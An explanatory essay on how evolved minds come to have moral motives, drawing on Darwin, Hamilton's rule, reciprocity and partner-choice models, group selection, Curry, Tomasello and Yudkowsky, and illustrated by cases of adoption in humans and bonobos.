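# Morality as a Natural Phenomenon: How Evolved Minds Come to Have Moral Motives

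## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers who study the evolution of morality try to explain how human beings, shaped by natural selection like every other animal, came to care about one another and to judge acts right or wrong. Charles Darwin took up the subject in *The Descent of Man* (1871), and biologists, psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have worked on it since. Nearly all of them accept that people are evolved animals and that people sometimes help others even when doing so leaves the helper worse off. They disagree about how evolution led people to help in this way, and about what an evolutionary origin would mean for morality.

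Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. It has no aims and no concern for anyone. Darwin saw that this made self-sacrifice hard to explain. A man ready to die rather than betray his comrades, he wrote, "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*). How, then, did a process that only multiplies copies of genes produce minds that care about other things?

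A woman adopts an unrelated baby girl. She gets up at three in the morning for her, spends her savings on her, and twenty years later would still run into traffic to save her. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, explain that some people find such cases paradoxical because, in evolutionary terms, the parent would have done better to devote the same resources to a child of her own.

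### Genes and relative fitness

A gene can exist in several variants. Selection at the level of genes is just the spread of variants that alter a body or behaviour in ways that make those variants more common in the next generation. The altered traits spread with them.

Fitness is how well a gene or an organism does, relative to others, at leaving copies or descendants. A small model in the same encyclopedia entry shows why the comparison with others matters. Animals meet in pairs, and each has inherited either helping or selfish behavior. Two helpers score 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish animals score 5 each. When a helper meets a selfish animal, the helper scores 0 and the selfish one 20. A population of helpers is therefore more than twice as well off as a population of selfish animals. But if half the animals are helpers and the pairs form at random, a helper averages 5.5 and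 a selfish animal 12.5. The selfish share then grows until no helpers remain and everyone scores 5. Selection makes the population worse off because it favors whichever type scores higher than the other, even when the average score falls.

Helpers can spread in this model only if they meet other helpers more often than chance would bring about. (If like always meets like, helpers score 11 and selfish animals 5.) Family life is the commonest way for that to happen, since relatives tend to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

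*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the one who receives the help, both in units of fitness, and *r* is their relatedness: the probability that the two share a given gene by descent from a common ancestor. For full siblings, and for parent and child, *r* is ½. For full cousins it is ⅛. For the adoptive mother and her daughter it is about zero, so no benefit to the girl, however large, makes up for the cost. A gene whose only effect was to make people raise unrelated children at the expense of their own would disappear.

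People do it anyway. The calculation is correct, but a creature built by natural selection isn't necessarily trying to act on it.

### Why a trait evolved, and what moves the creature that has it

"Why does she love the child?" can be a question about how a trait evolved or about a person's motive. Parental love evolved because ancestors who felt it raised more surviving children than those who did not. The woman's motive is what moves her when the baby cries. Biologists and philosophers have worked hard to keep the two questions apart, because it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

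The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation-executer acts on drives that raised its ancestors' fitness, without itself aiming at fitness. They argue, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and fit its behaviour to that situation. Selection works only through what raised fitness in the past.

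Taste is the standard example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, discusses it in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. Today they are cheap and liking them can shorten a person's life, but the taste for them has not changed. Someone whose goal was to spread their genes would eat biscuits only if they were starving.

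Yudkowsky's companion essay *Thou Art Godshatter* grants that an animal that wants to leave descendants is possible in principle, and offers a reason why selection never produced one. To act on a desire for fitness, an animal has to work out what raises fitness, and no human being had the concept until the twentieth century. Long before any brain could reason about the distant future, brains learned from rewards, and the rewards that evolved were for immediate things that usually went along with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, a finished nest, or a sibling out of danger. When human ancestors became capable of planning, they planned how to get what they already wanted. Nobody has tested this reconstruction as history, but it fits well with the fact that even people who fully understand evolutionary theory use contraception.

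Biologists often model animals as maximisers of what Hamilton called inclusive fitness (an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness), and the models predict behaviour well. As long as the surroundings resemble those in which the drives evolved, it is therefore about right to say that "maximising fitness" and "executing adaptations" describe the same thing, the first by its result and the second by its mechanism. Once the surroundings change, the two descriptions give different predictions, and the predictions based on drives are correct.

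### What this explains about the adoptive mother

Kin selection does not require animals to know who their kin are. If the young in a bird's nest are nearly always its own, a bird that feeds whatever is there will do nearly as well as one that can test for relatedness. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Human parental love may likewise respond to signs such as smallness, helplessness and daily closeness, all of which are also present with an adopted baby.

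Evidence from other animals fits that reading. Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues (2021), in *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group*, describe a female, Marie, who already had two dependent young when she adopted Flora, an infant aged about two and a half from outside her group. Marie carried Flora, shared food and a nest with her, and let her suckle. A much older female, Chio, adopted another outsider, Ruby. Genetic tests showed no kinship through the maternal line in either case. Both adopters had already reared young, so neither needed the practice, and the researchers suggest that a strong general attraction to infants, together with the species' tolerance of outsiders, drove the adoptions. Relatedness still made some difference to how Marie treated the three young, though. Observers recorded her grooming one of them on 96 occasions, and only 13 of those were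 with Flora.

Pregnancy does not seem to be necessary either. Virgin female rats start to mother pups after enough steady exposure to them, according to the review *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period*. In humans, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, studied 89 first-time parents, including gay men who were their child's main carers. They measured the parents' brain responses to infant stimuli, their parenting behaviour and their levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Among the gay men, genetic and adoptive fathers did not differ on any of these measures, according to a review by Giannotti, Gemignani and colleagues (2022), *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*. This is one study with small groups, so it could have missed a modest difference.

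Adoptive parents also tend to invest heavily in their children. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, found that American couples who adopted invested more in their children than other families did, and about as much as two biological parents after accounting for income and education. In Taiwan, some families historically adopted girls to marry their sons. These girls would carry on the family line, so kin selection predicts that they should have fared better than girls adopted for other reasons. Using historical records, Mattison and colleagues found that both groups died less often than biological daughters, but that the advantage was larger for the girls with no marriage planned.

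The evolutionary account explains why parental love exists, why it is so strong, and why a helpless infant triggers it. It does not support the idea that the adoptive mother is secretly serving her genes. Raising the girl does not help those genes spread, and nothing in the account implies that the mother has a hidden goal besides the one she would tell you about, which is that the girl be well and happy.

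Some biologists describe such cases as a "misfiring" of instincts that once aided reproduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* applies the word to a person who sends money to children in a distant country. The term is accurate about gene copies but otherwise misleading. Yudkowsky points out that a screwdriver's purpose was in its maker's mind, not in the metal. Parental love had no maker, so the mother is not failing at a task that anyone set her. The encyclopedia also allows that the donor may be acting on values reached by reflection, in which case no instinct has misfired. The same could be true of many people who adopt, since adoption usually follows months of forms and deliberation.

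### Two kinds of altruism

Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good as an end in itself, whether or not that affects anyone's fitness.

| Case | Lowers own fitness, raises another's? | Wants another's good as an end? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worker bee dies stinging an animal that attacks the hive | Yes | Presumably not |
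| A mother raises her own child out of love | Usually not: the child counts towards her fitness | Yes |
| A mother adopts a child in place of having another | Yes | Yes |
| A shopkeeper gives honest change only to keep customers | No | No |

(Chio the bonobo, probably past childbearing, may have given up few descendants or none by adopting Ruby. If so, her care hardly counts as evolutionary altruism, whatever she felt.)

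Wanting something "as an end in itself" means wanting it for its own sake, whereas people want most things because they expect them to lead to something else. The adoptive mother wants to find the thermometer because she wants to know whether the baby has a fever, and she wants to know that because she wants the baby to be well. She is a psychological altruist if the chain stops there, but not if she wants the baby well only so that she can stop feeling anxious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls the last link an ultimate desire, and defines egoism as the claim that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Psychologists have run experiments to find out where the chain stops. Evolutionary theory alone does not settle the question, because a parent who wants a child's good for its own sake may look after the child at least as reliably as one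 who wants relief from anxiety.

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that the origin of a desire affects how to classify it. They argue that if someone came to want another's good because wanting it had brought rewards, the desire has a selfish source. They still count it as altruism, but of a kind they call "non-classical".

### From love to morality

Morality involves more than love. Suppose the adoptive mother also has a son by birth and notices that she goes to him a little more quickly than to her adopted child. (American time-use records suggest that parents in such families spend less time, on average, with the adopted child.) She thinks this is unfair, feels guilty, and makes herself change. This response comes from her moral sense, or conscience, which is the capacity to judge acts right or wrong and to be moved by the judgment itself. Her neighbours think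 parents should treat adopted children like their own, and would think less of her if she didn't. This is a norm, a shared rule of conduct that people follow and expect others to follow.

A person has a moral motive when they want to help, be fair or follow a norm, and not merely as a means to their own advantage. The term is broader than psychological altruism because it includes motives such as wanting to do one's duty, which is neither self-interested nor a desire for any particular person's well-being.

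Naturalism is the view that natural causes can explain morality, without gods or other supernatural agents. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The two views concern different questions, so a person can hold both. For example, someone can believe that evolution and culture gave us a conscience and also that cruelty to the girl would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

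When people say that morality has a supernatural source, they may mean that a god gave human beings a conscience, or that a god's nature or commands make right acts right. Both claims conflict with naturalism as defined here. But they may mean only that belief in gods makes people behave well, as when the mother divides things fairly because she thinks God is watching. An atheist can accept this, because beliefs are part of human psychology and can change conduct whether or not they are true.

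### Three questions in one

The question "Could evolution have produced morality?" has several parts, and a lot of confusion comes from answering one and treating the rest as settled.

People who ask about the human moral sense may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether social animals with enough intelligence were likely to develop a conscience, or whether it was a fluke. The second is whether the content of this conscience was to be expected, such as its approval of adopting orphans and disapproval of leaving them to die. The third is whether that content is correct, for example whether people really ought to look after orphans.

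The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the capacity for moral judgment and the content of moral judgments can have separate explanations. Selection may have favoured the capacity, while people work out what to judge by reasoning, much as they do in physics. Or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolutionarily old emotions determine most of what people use it to condemn. Whether moral judgments are correct is a further question. A complete account of how morality evolved would explain what people in fact think and feel, but could leave open how they should live. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, since some think that learning where a moral belief came from can be a reason to stop trusting it.

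An intelligent species whose parents know their own young by smell and feel nothing for any others might well have norms, guilt and a strong sense of duty, and regard adoption as a kind of theft from one's real children. Someone could correctly predict that such a species would develop a conscience and still be wrong about how it would view orphans. Whether that view is mistaken is a further question, which we can't answer by counting the descendants of those who hold it.

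There are four competing views of how evolved minds come to have moral motives. The first is that social animals can be expected to develop a moral sense once they are intelligent enough to remember, compare and regret what they have done. The second, which Yudkowsky set out in a dialogue in 2008, is that our values look like an astonishing coincidence only because we judge them by those same values. The third is that evolution produced feelings such as sympathy and resentment, and culture and reasoning built morality on them. The fourth is that natural causes alone cannot explain morality, even if they explain a lot about kindness.

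## The view that intelligent social animals will develop a moral sense

Darwin gave the classic statement of this view in *The Descent of Man*, where he thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came near the human level. Two years earlier, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, publicly doubted that it could account for the human mind or for morality. According to *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (Hale, 2021), one of Darwin's main aims in the book was to answer Wallace.

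Darwin expected all intelligent social animals to have some idea of duty, but he did not expect them all to agree about right and wrong. He wrote that people who lived like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers.

### Darwin's four steps

Darwin begins by noting that social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for one another and help one another. In one of his examples, a large male baboon in Abyssinia came back down a mountainside, towards a pack of dogs, to fetch a six-month-old that the troop had left behind. Darwin supposed that such feelings grew out of the affection between parents and young. Animals that enjoyed company escaped dangers that killed solitary ones, so the enjoyment of company spread. These social feelings extended only to members of the same community, and Darwin thought this was as true of early humans as of baboons.

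Memory is the next and most important part of the argument. Darwin asked why a man who has followed his strongest desire later feels that he ought to have followed a weaker one. His answer is that desires differ in how long they last as well as in strength. Suppose a hungry man steals food from a companion. His hunger is stronger at that moment than his attachment to the companion, but an hour later the hunger has gone and he can barely recall it, while the attachment has not changed. He cannot stop himself remembering, so he compares a faint impression of hunger with an attachment he still feels, and the comparison is painful. He resolves to act differently next time.

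Darwin used swallows to illustrate how remorse depends on memory. Late in autumn, swallows often desert their last brood because the urge to migrate persists all day and eventually prevails when the nestlings are out of sight. The urge stops once the mother reaches the south. Darwin wrote that if she had a human mind and could not help picturing her young dying of cold, she would then feel an "agony of remorse".

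Language then lets members of a community tell one another how they want everyone to behave, and this common opinion becomes the chief guide to conduct. Darwin thought common opinion could guide people this way only because they already care what their companions feel about them. This concern also explains why people feel pangs of conscience about things that hurt nobody, such as a small breach of etiquette that they are still ashamed of years later.

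The last stage in Darwin's account is habit. Someone who has resisted temptation often enough no longer has to struggle, and even when hungry doesn't think of stealing. Darwin suspected that children might inherit habits their parents had acquired through practice. Biologists have since abandoned that idea, but the rest of the account doesn't depend on it, because parents can also pass on habits through upbringing.

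The argument is weak at the step about memory, because social feelings are not the only ones that last. Darwin himself admitted that the wish for another man's property is about as persistent as any desire, and a steadily ambitious man might look back on a moment of generosity and regret it. Darwin replied that a man whose selfish desires still outweigh his sympathies when he looks back is "essentially a bad man", restrained only by fear of punishment and long-run self-interest. That description is probably right, but it means that the account predicts a conscience only in animals whose concern for others is strong and steady enough to outweigh their selfish desires in retrospect. The account therefore depends heavily on whether natural selection can produce such concern, a question biologists now know much more about than Darwin did.

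### Helping relatives and returning favours

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains and *c* is the fitness the helper loses. Suppose the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3. Between full siblings, ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for helping spreads. If the sibling gained only 2, the gene would break even. Between full cousins, ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, so the gene dies out. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had this arithmetic in mind when he joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

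This explains the family affection from which Darwin started, but little beyond the family. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals could help each other by taking turns.

Suppose two animals meet, and each can pay 1 to give the other 3. If both help, each comes out 2 ahead. If one helps and the other only takes, the taker gets 3 and the helper loses 1. In a single meeting, taking pays better whatever the other animal does. Now let there be a probability *w*, after every meeting, that the same two will meet again. They will then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. A simple strategy called tit-for-tat is to help at the first meeting and from then on to copy whatever the partner did last time. Two animals that play it help each other throughout, and each earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A cheat paired with a tit-for-tat player takes *b* once and gets nothing afterwards.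 Helping therefore does better when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*

If helping gives the recipient 3 units and takes 1 from the helper, helping does better than cheating only if the chance of meeting again is more than one in three. If the chance is one in two, the pair meet twice on average, and each helper gains 4 units where a cheat would gain 3. If it is one in five, they meet 1.25 times on average, and each helper gains 2.5, less than the cheat's 3.

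When that condition holds, cheats cannot invade a population of helpers. But it doesn't explain how helping got started, since a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats loses 1 to each new partner and never gets it back. However, if *w* is 0.9, so that partners meet ten times on average, tit-for-tat beats cheating once more than one animal in eighteen plays it, and a family living together might be enough to reach that share.

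Mistakes cause another problem. When one tit-for-tat player accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates, and they can go on punishing each other for a long time. A more generous strategy, which sometimes helps even after a refusal, avoids this. With these numbers, it can overlook two refusals in three and still not be worth exploiting.

People stop doing favours for a friend who never returns them, but they may keep helping a close relative who gives nothing back. In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019) treat differences like this as evidence against a single moral faculty. They expect "the moral sense" to be a number of systems that evolved for different reasons, each producing its own intuitions about how people ought to behave. For example, sharing food widely makes sense when a hunt's success is mostly luck, because everyone has bad days. It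 makes less sense when success depends on effort, so people's intuitions about who deserves a share should differ between the two cases.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

People also help strangers whom they will never see again. Reputation can make this pay. Let *q* be the probability that you know how the person in front of you has treated others, and suppose that most people help anyone they don't know to be a cheat. A helper in such a population receives *b* and pays *c*. A cheat pays nothing, but receives *b* only from those who haven't heard about him, which comes to *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Helping does better when *b* − *c* is greater than *b*(1 − *q*), or

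*q* > *c*/*b*

With the same numbers as before, people must know the reputations of more than a third of those they deal with. An animal that has to see everything for itself will struggle to do that, but gossip makes it easy. This helps explain why public opinion would have the power Darwin attributed to it, since once people talk, praise and blame affect who gets help.

None of this settles how much anyone should give or how two people should divide what they have produced together. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) tries to explain this through partner choice, the selection that arises because individuals choose whom to cooperate with and leave bad partners. A tit-for-tat player cannot leave its partner and can only refuse to help, but many real animals can leave. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger reef fish, known as clients, and sometimes cheat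 by eating a client's mucus. The client then goes to another cleaner. It only wants a better cleaner and has no need to punish the cheat, but the cheat still loses a client.

Being able to leave for another partner can make shares more equal. If two foragers can bring in 10 units of food together and nothing alone, and neither has anyone else to work with, the stronger can keep 9, because the weaker is better off with 1 than with none. Almost any split is then stable, and strength or stubbornness decides which one they get. In a band full of possible partners, most of whom split evenly, the weaker forager turns down 1, because she can get 5 with someone else. She can't hold out for 7, because her partner can leave too. What each could get elsewhere determines the shares, so if both could do equally well elsewhere, they share equally even if one is much stronger.

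The same reasoning applies to unequal contributions. Someone who puts in three units of effort to a partner's one should get three times as much, because otherwise she would do better taking the smaller role in three other ventures. An unusually good hunter gets a larger share because any team she joined would do well. Baumard and colleagues point out that this is Aristotle's principle of proportion, and they derive it without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

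Some evidence suggests that our ancestors could choose partners this way. Anthropologists describe the Hadza of Tanzania as constantly joining and leaving camps, often to get away from a quarrel. Among the Chenchu of India, a man could usually move to one of two or three other groups, but if he was notorious for bad behaviour he might find that none would keep him for long.

But the derivation depends heavily on people being able to leave. It gives no reason to expect fair treatment for a captive, or for anyone whom no other group would take. It also implies that people with little to offer will get little, whereas many people believe that the helpless have a claim on us. Baumard and colleagues partly address this by comparing mutual help to fire insurance, in which every member pays, only those whose houses burn down collect, and everybody gains on average by belonging. That would explain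 helping a neighbour who breaks a leg, but it is a weaker explanation for helping someone who could never have contributed.

### The dispute over group selection

Kin selection, reciprocity, reputation and partner choice can all operate within a single community. Darwin also relied on competition between communities. Since men who die for their comrades often leave no children, he doubted that selection within a tribe could make such men common. He saw two partial solutions. People would learn that help usually brings help in return, which he called a "low motive" but thought could grow into a real habit of kindness. They would also come to love praise and dread blame, which he thought a much more powerful influence. But he concluded that high moral standards give a man and his children little or no advantage over their neighbours, though they give "an immense advantage to one tribe over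 another". Tribes with many brave and sympathetic members would replace the others, a process Darwin considered natural selection.

The difficulty is that selection within tribes pulls the other way. Brave tribes may win wars, but inside each of them the men who hang back leave more children. The outcome depends on which process is faster, and a simple model shows what it takes. A population consists of *m* groups. Each group can grow to *n* members and then splits in two, and whenever one splits, another dies out. Selfish members gain ground in every mixed group, but groups of helpers grow and split sooner. If selection is weak and splits are rare, helping spreads when

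*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, *n*/*m* has to be less than 2, so if groups have up to 100 people, more than 50 groups must be competing. That isn't absurd for human prehistory. But the model also assumes that children stay in the group where they were born, whereas foragers move between groups. Movement makes groups more alike, and group selection depends on differences between them. The mobility that makes partner choice effective therefore tends to weaken group selection, unless people who move tend to seek out others of similar character.

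Biologists have argued over group selection for sixty years. Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) popularized the gene-centred view, wrote that some well-known defenders of group selection had got their biology "totally and utterly wrong". The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later revived the idea, and the biologist E. O. Wilson came to accept it. Historians of science have also debated what Darwin meant. Michael Ruse reads him as believing in selection among individuals. Robert Richards thinks Darwin believed in selection among groups made up largely of relatives, a view close to Hamilton's. Sober and Wilson attribute to him a broader theory in which culture also matters. Hale remarks that many of those involved would like to show that Darwin agreed with them.

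Even if the critics are right that group selection has been weak, most of the case still stands. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, in an interview with ProSocial World (2014), argued that a gene-centred view already explains why families, coalitions and hierarchies form and last. Darwin's step about memory also holds, because it requires only that an animal have lasting social feelings, however it acquired them.

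Without group selection, biology explains fairly well why people split a catch evenly, but much less well why a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save men he isn't related to. People look for partners who will treat them fairly, and Baumard and colleagues say this does not favour a person who would sacrifice everything for the greater good, since he might sacrifice his partners too. Darwin suggested an explanation of heroism that doesn't depend on genes. He wrote that a man who dies for glory may do his tribe more good by his example than by leaving children with his own high character.

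### From cooperation to morality

A critic can accept every formula above and still object that the formulas explain helpful behaviour but not morality. Bacteria cooperate, and nobody thinks they have a conscience. Baumard and colleagues raise this objection themselves and strengthen it by pointing out that love of family and friends leads people to favour some over others, which morality often forbids. Kin selection can explain why the adoptive mother goes a little faster to her son by birth, but we still need to explain why she thinks this is unfair and feels guilty about it.

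Darwin explained the moral sense by the capacity for reflection. He defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, so he would not call a Newfoundland dog moral for pulling a child out of the water. Reflection explains how an animal might come to judge its own conduct, but it does much less to explain why that judgement should be impartial.

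Baumard and colleagues imagine that you are choosing between two possible partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so benefits him, while Ann does it because she thinks she should. Sooner or later there will be a chance to cheat you without risk, and Bob will take it. If you can tell which partner is which, you would be wise to choose Ann.

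Baumard and colleagues think people can often tell whether someone cares about fairness or is only calculating, because motives show in small ways, such as how long someone hesitates. They cite an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues in which people condemned a hospital administrator for agonising over whether to save a boy's life or a million dollars, even when he ended up saving the boy. Someone who is fair only out of calculation also has to work out, every time, whether anyone will find out if he cheats, and a single mistake can ruin his reputation with people he has never met. For most people, being trustworthy may therefore be the easiest way to look trustworthy. So Baumard and colleagues propose that morality evolved in two stages. At first people shared fairly out of calculation, because partners left them if they didn't. Then competition for partners favoured those who cared about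 fairness for its own sake.

An attraction of this proposal is that a real concern for fairness can benefit even the first person to have it. Unlike a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats, who loses out, a single Ann in a population of Bobs is the partner everyone prefers. The proposal does depend on how well people can spot a Bob. If it were easy to imitate Ann perfectly, imitators would do better than she does, and the existence of charming, successful sociopaths suggests that detection is far from perfect. But it may only have to be good enough that most people would probably do worse by faking a concern for fairness than by having one.

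In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality simply is the collection of evolved and invented solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, to identify seven such problems.

| Recurrent problem | Conduct that people should regard as good |
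| --- | --- |
| Whether to help those who share one's genes | Caring for children and other family |
| How to act together when all gain by it | Loyalty to the group, keeping to local conventions |
| How to trade help without being cheated | Returning favours, gratitude, making amends, taking revenge |
| How to win a contest without a ruinous fight | Bravery, skill, generous displays of strength |
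| How to lose a contest without a ruinous fight | Respect, humility, obedience |
| How to divide something that both sides want | Fair shares, compromise, taking turns |
| Who keeps something that one side already holds | Respect for property |

Curry and colleagues count bravery and obedience as ways to cooperate because two rivals who settle a dispute by showing their strength, after which the weaker gives way, both avoid the injuries of a fight. Guilt and blame fit in because the same instincts and rules that move people to cooperate also give them standards for judging everyone else. Curry and colleagues predict that people everywhere will approve of all seven kinds of conduct, except where one of them gets in the way of some larger cooperation. That is why people don't admire loyalty among bank robbers, and do admire an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime.

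The list's great merit is that it is specific enough for researchers to check against what different societies approve of. It is also broader than an account based on fairness alone, and fits better with the many separate systems that Cosmides and colleagues expect. But calling morality a set of solutions to cooperation problems is partly a decision about how to use the word. Many people feel strongly about sexual or dietary purity even where nobody's cooperation seems to be at stake, yet Curry and colleagues must predict that purity is not a separate part of morality. The list also doesn't explain why breaking one of these rules feels wrong, while breaking other useful rules feels merely stupid.

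The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2018) tries to explain that feeling in *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, starting from how chimpanzees behave. When a party of males surrounds a monkey, each blocks an escape route to improve his own chances of catching it. The one who catches it would eat it all if he could, and lets others tear off pieces only because he would lose more by fighting them. Chimpanzees have friends and lasting relationships, but when they find food, each scrambles for its own.

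About two million years ago the climate became cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys such as baboons began to outcompete early humans for food. Early humans may have turned to scavenging for a time. Tomasello thinks that by perhaps 400,000 years ago some of them were getting most of their food by working together, and anyone others refused to work with went hungry. Two partners hunting antelope knew that one had to chase and the other had to spear, that each could do either job, and that the hunt would fail without both of them. So they came to see each other as equally deserving of the meat. They also made commitments to each other before setting out. A partner who broke a commitment and wanted to be taken back had to agree that the other's anger was justified. On Tomasello's account, to feel guilty is to judge oneself as the wronged partner would.

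Up to this point, morality governed how partners treated each other face to face. By about 150,000 years ago, populations had grown and groups were competing, and people began to depend on a whole cultural group that included strangers. They recognised fellow members by how they talked and prepared food, and survival came to depend on conforming. Some of the group's norms were only about fitting in. Others built on the older feelings of sympathy and fairness between partners, and these became moral norms. Because everyone in the group shared them and had grown up with them, they seemed to be the right way to treat people, and no longer just what a partner wanted.

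Tomasello thinks this adds something that concern for reputation alone cannot. A person who worries about reputation asks what others will think of them. Tomasello's early humans also judged themselves, each asking what "we", the group that included them, thought of what they had done. A later article, *The moral psychology of obligation* (Tomasello, 2019), treats the sense of obligation as a distinctly human motivation that psychologists have largely overlooked.

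In *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality* (2018), the philosopher Philip Pettit doubts whether Tomasello's story shows why these foragers would have begun to think in terms of respect, desert and commitment. The doubt is fair, because although splitting the meat evenly would have kept their partners, they could have done it out of habit or liking, without thinking that the other person deserved half. Tomasello makes it easy to see how useful that thought would have been, but he doesn't show how the foragers came to have it. Tomasello also says that he is telling an evolutionary story and not working from the details of the fossils, so the dates and the order of events are best guesses.

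Tomasello's account bears on Darwin's claim that intelligent social animals would "inevitably" develop a moral sense. Chimpanzees are clever and very social, yet if Tomasello is right, it took a food shortage and several million years to push one line of apes beyond their kind of social life. A species whose members could always feed themselves alone might never have moved beyond it. Darwin could answer that he was speaking only of animals with an intellect close to ours, which chimpanzees don't have. Whether that answer works depends on how an animal gets such an intellect. If it requires needing partners and learning to see things from their side, any species that has it will already have had the experience that Tomasello thinks made us moral, and Darwin's prediction should hold. But if a species could become that clever without depending on partners, its members might have lasting friendships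 and excellent memories and still see nothing wrong with keeping all the meat for themselves.

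## The view that our values seem a coincidence only from within

Darwin expected every intelligent social animal to have a conscience, but he thought that what it felt obliged to do would depend on how it lived. In a beehive, workers kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill the daughters who could replace them. If people grew up in those conditions, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. They would still have consciences, and a woman who spared her brother in a moment of tenderness might lie awake for weeks afterwards because her attachment to the hive would outlast the tenderness.

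Darwin proposed a single moral standard for animals and people, the general good of the community, so he did not take the bees as proof that one morality is as good as another. By the general good he meant rearing as many healthy and vigorous individuals as conditions allow. Since he believed that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of the hive, he could say that bees and people serve the same end in different circumstances. He also thought that social instincts, with the help of intellect and habit, lead naturally to the golden rule. He doesn't explain how a woman who kills her brothers could live by that rule, though perhaps she would agree that she ought to have been killed if she had been born male.

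Two of his contemporaries objected to the example. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would not survive the general acceptance of his theory, and Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in virtue so weakly. A better answer to Sidgwick would have been that a bee who could reason might well find a gentler method, but only if she already minded the killing. Otherwise, it is hard to see what her reasoning would start from.

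The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature* quotes a letter in which Darwin told Cobbe that Kant had looked "exclusively into his own mind", while he himself had looked at the moral sense from the outside, by way of apes. Cobbe replied that philosophers' minds needed explaining as much as dogs' minds did. The same contrast between inside and outside views is central to Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue between a questioner, who remains amazed that a mindless process made creatures who love, and an answerer, who keeps replying that it is no mystery.

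### From a mother's love to Gandhi

The dialogue begins with a mother's love for both her own and adopted children, and with friendship between unrelated people. The answerer explains these through kin selection, evolved drives and returned favours, and adds that the most dangerous person in a hunter-gatherer band may be the one with the most allies.

The questioner then asks why natural selection wouldn't eliminate the willingness to die for one's friends. The answerer points out that people try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and give true friendship only to those who seem to return it. Someone with many true friends is far more formidable than someone with the same number of allies of convenience. So a willingness to die for one's friends can spread if the benefits of the loyalty it wins outweigh the occasional death. Baumard and colleagues explain sincere fairness in much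 the same way, and both explanations depend on people being fairly hard to fool.

Gandhi is harder to explain, because he tried to serve people whether or not they would ever serve him. The explanation requires a longer chain of causes. People argue about what their group should do, and a person who can persuade others that his policy is what they want gains influence. People therefore evolved the ability to treat "What should be done?" as a question they can argue over. When they argue, they appeal to built-in feelings about fairness, duty, pain and empathy. They also like simple moral rules, probably because their brains already preferred simple explanations of everything else, and some rules spread from person to person better than others. In Gandhi, this process produced the belief that you should never hurt people, and he acted on it.

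The questioner objects that this could explain any possible human behaviour. The answerer replies that unless Gandhi was magic, some chain of natural causes must have produced him. That is true, but it doesn't support this particular chain. One reader, commenting on *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, complained that the answerer falls back on "it has to work somehow" to avoid admitting that he doesn't know.

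The complaint is fair. A conqueror's belief that his own people come first is also a simple rule that appeals to built-in feelings, in this case loyalty, and spreads very well. The same ingredients account for both him and Gandhi, so they can't explain why one of them became Gandhi. The comments under the dialogue also show how easy it is to produce such explanations. When a reader asked for an evolutionary explanation of music, another suggested that early hunters had made sounds to remind themselves of the hunt. The first objected that Bach doesn't help anyone hunt, and the other added that women had started choosing mates by the quality of their hunting music. A third reader said this was how evolutionary psychology had got its reputation for just-so stories.

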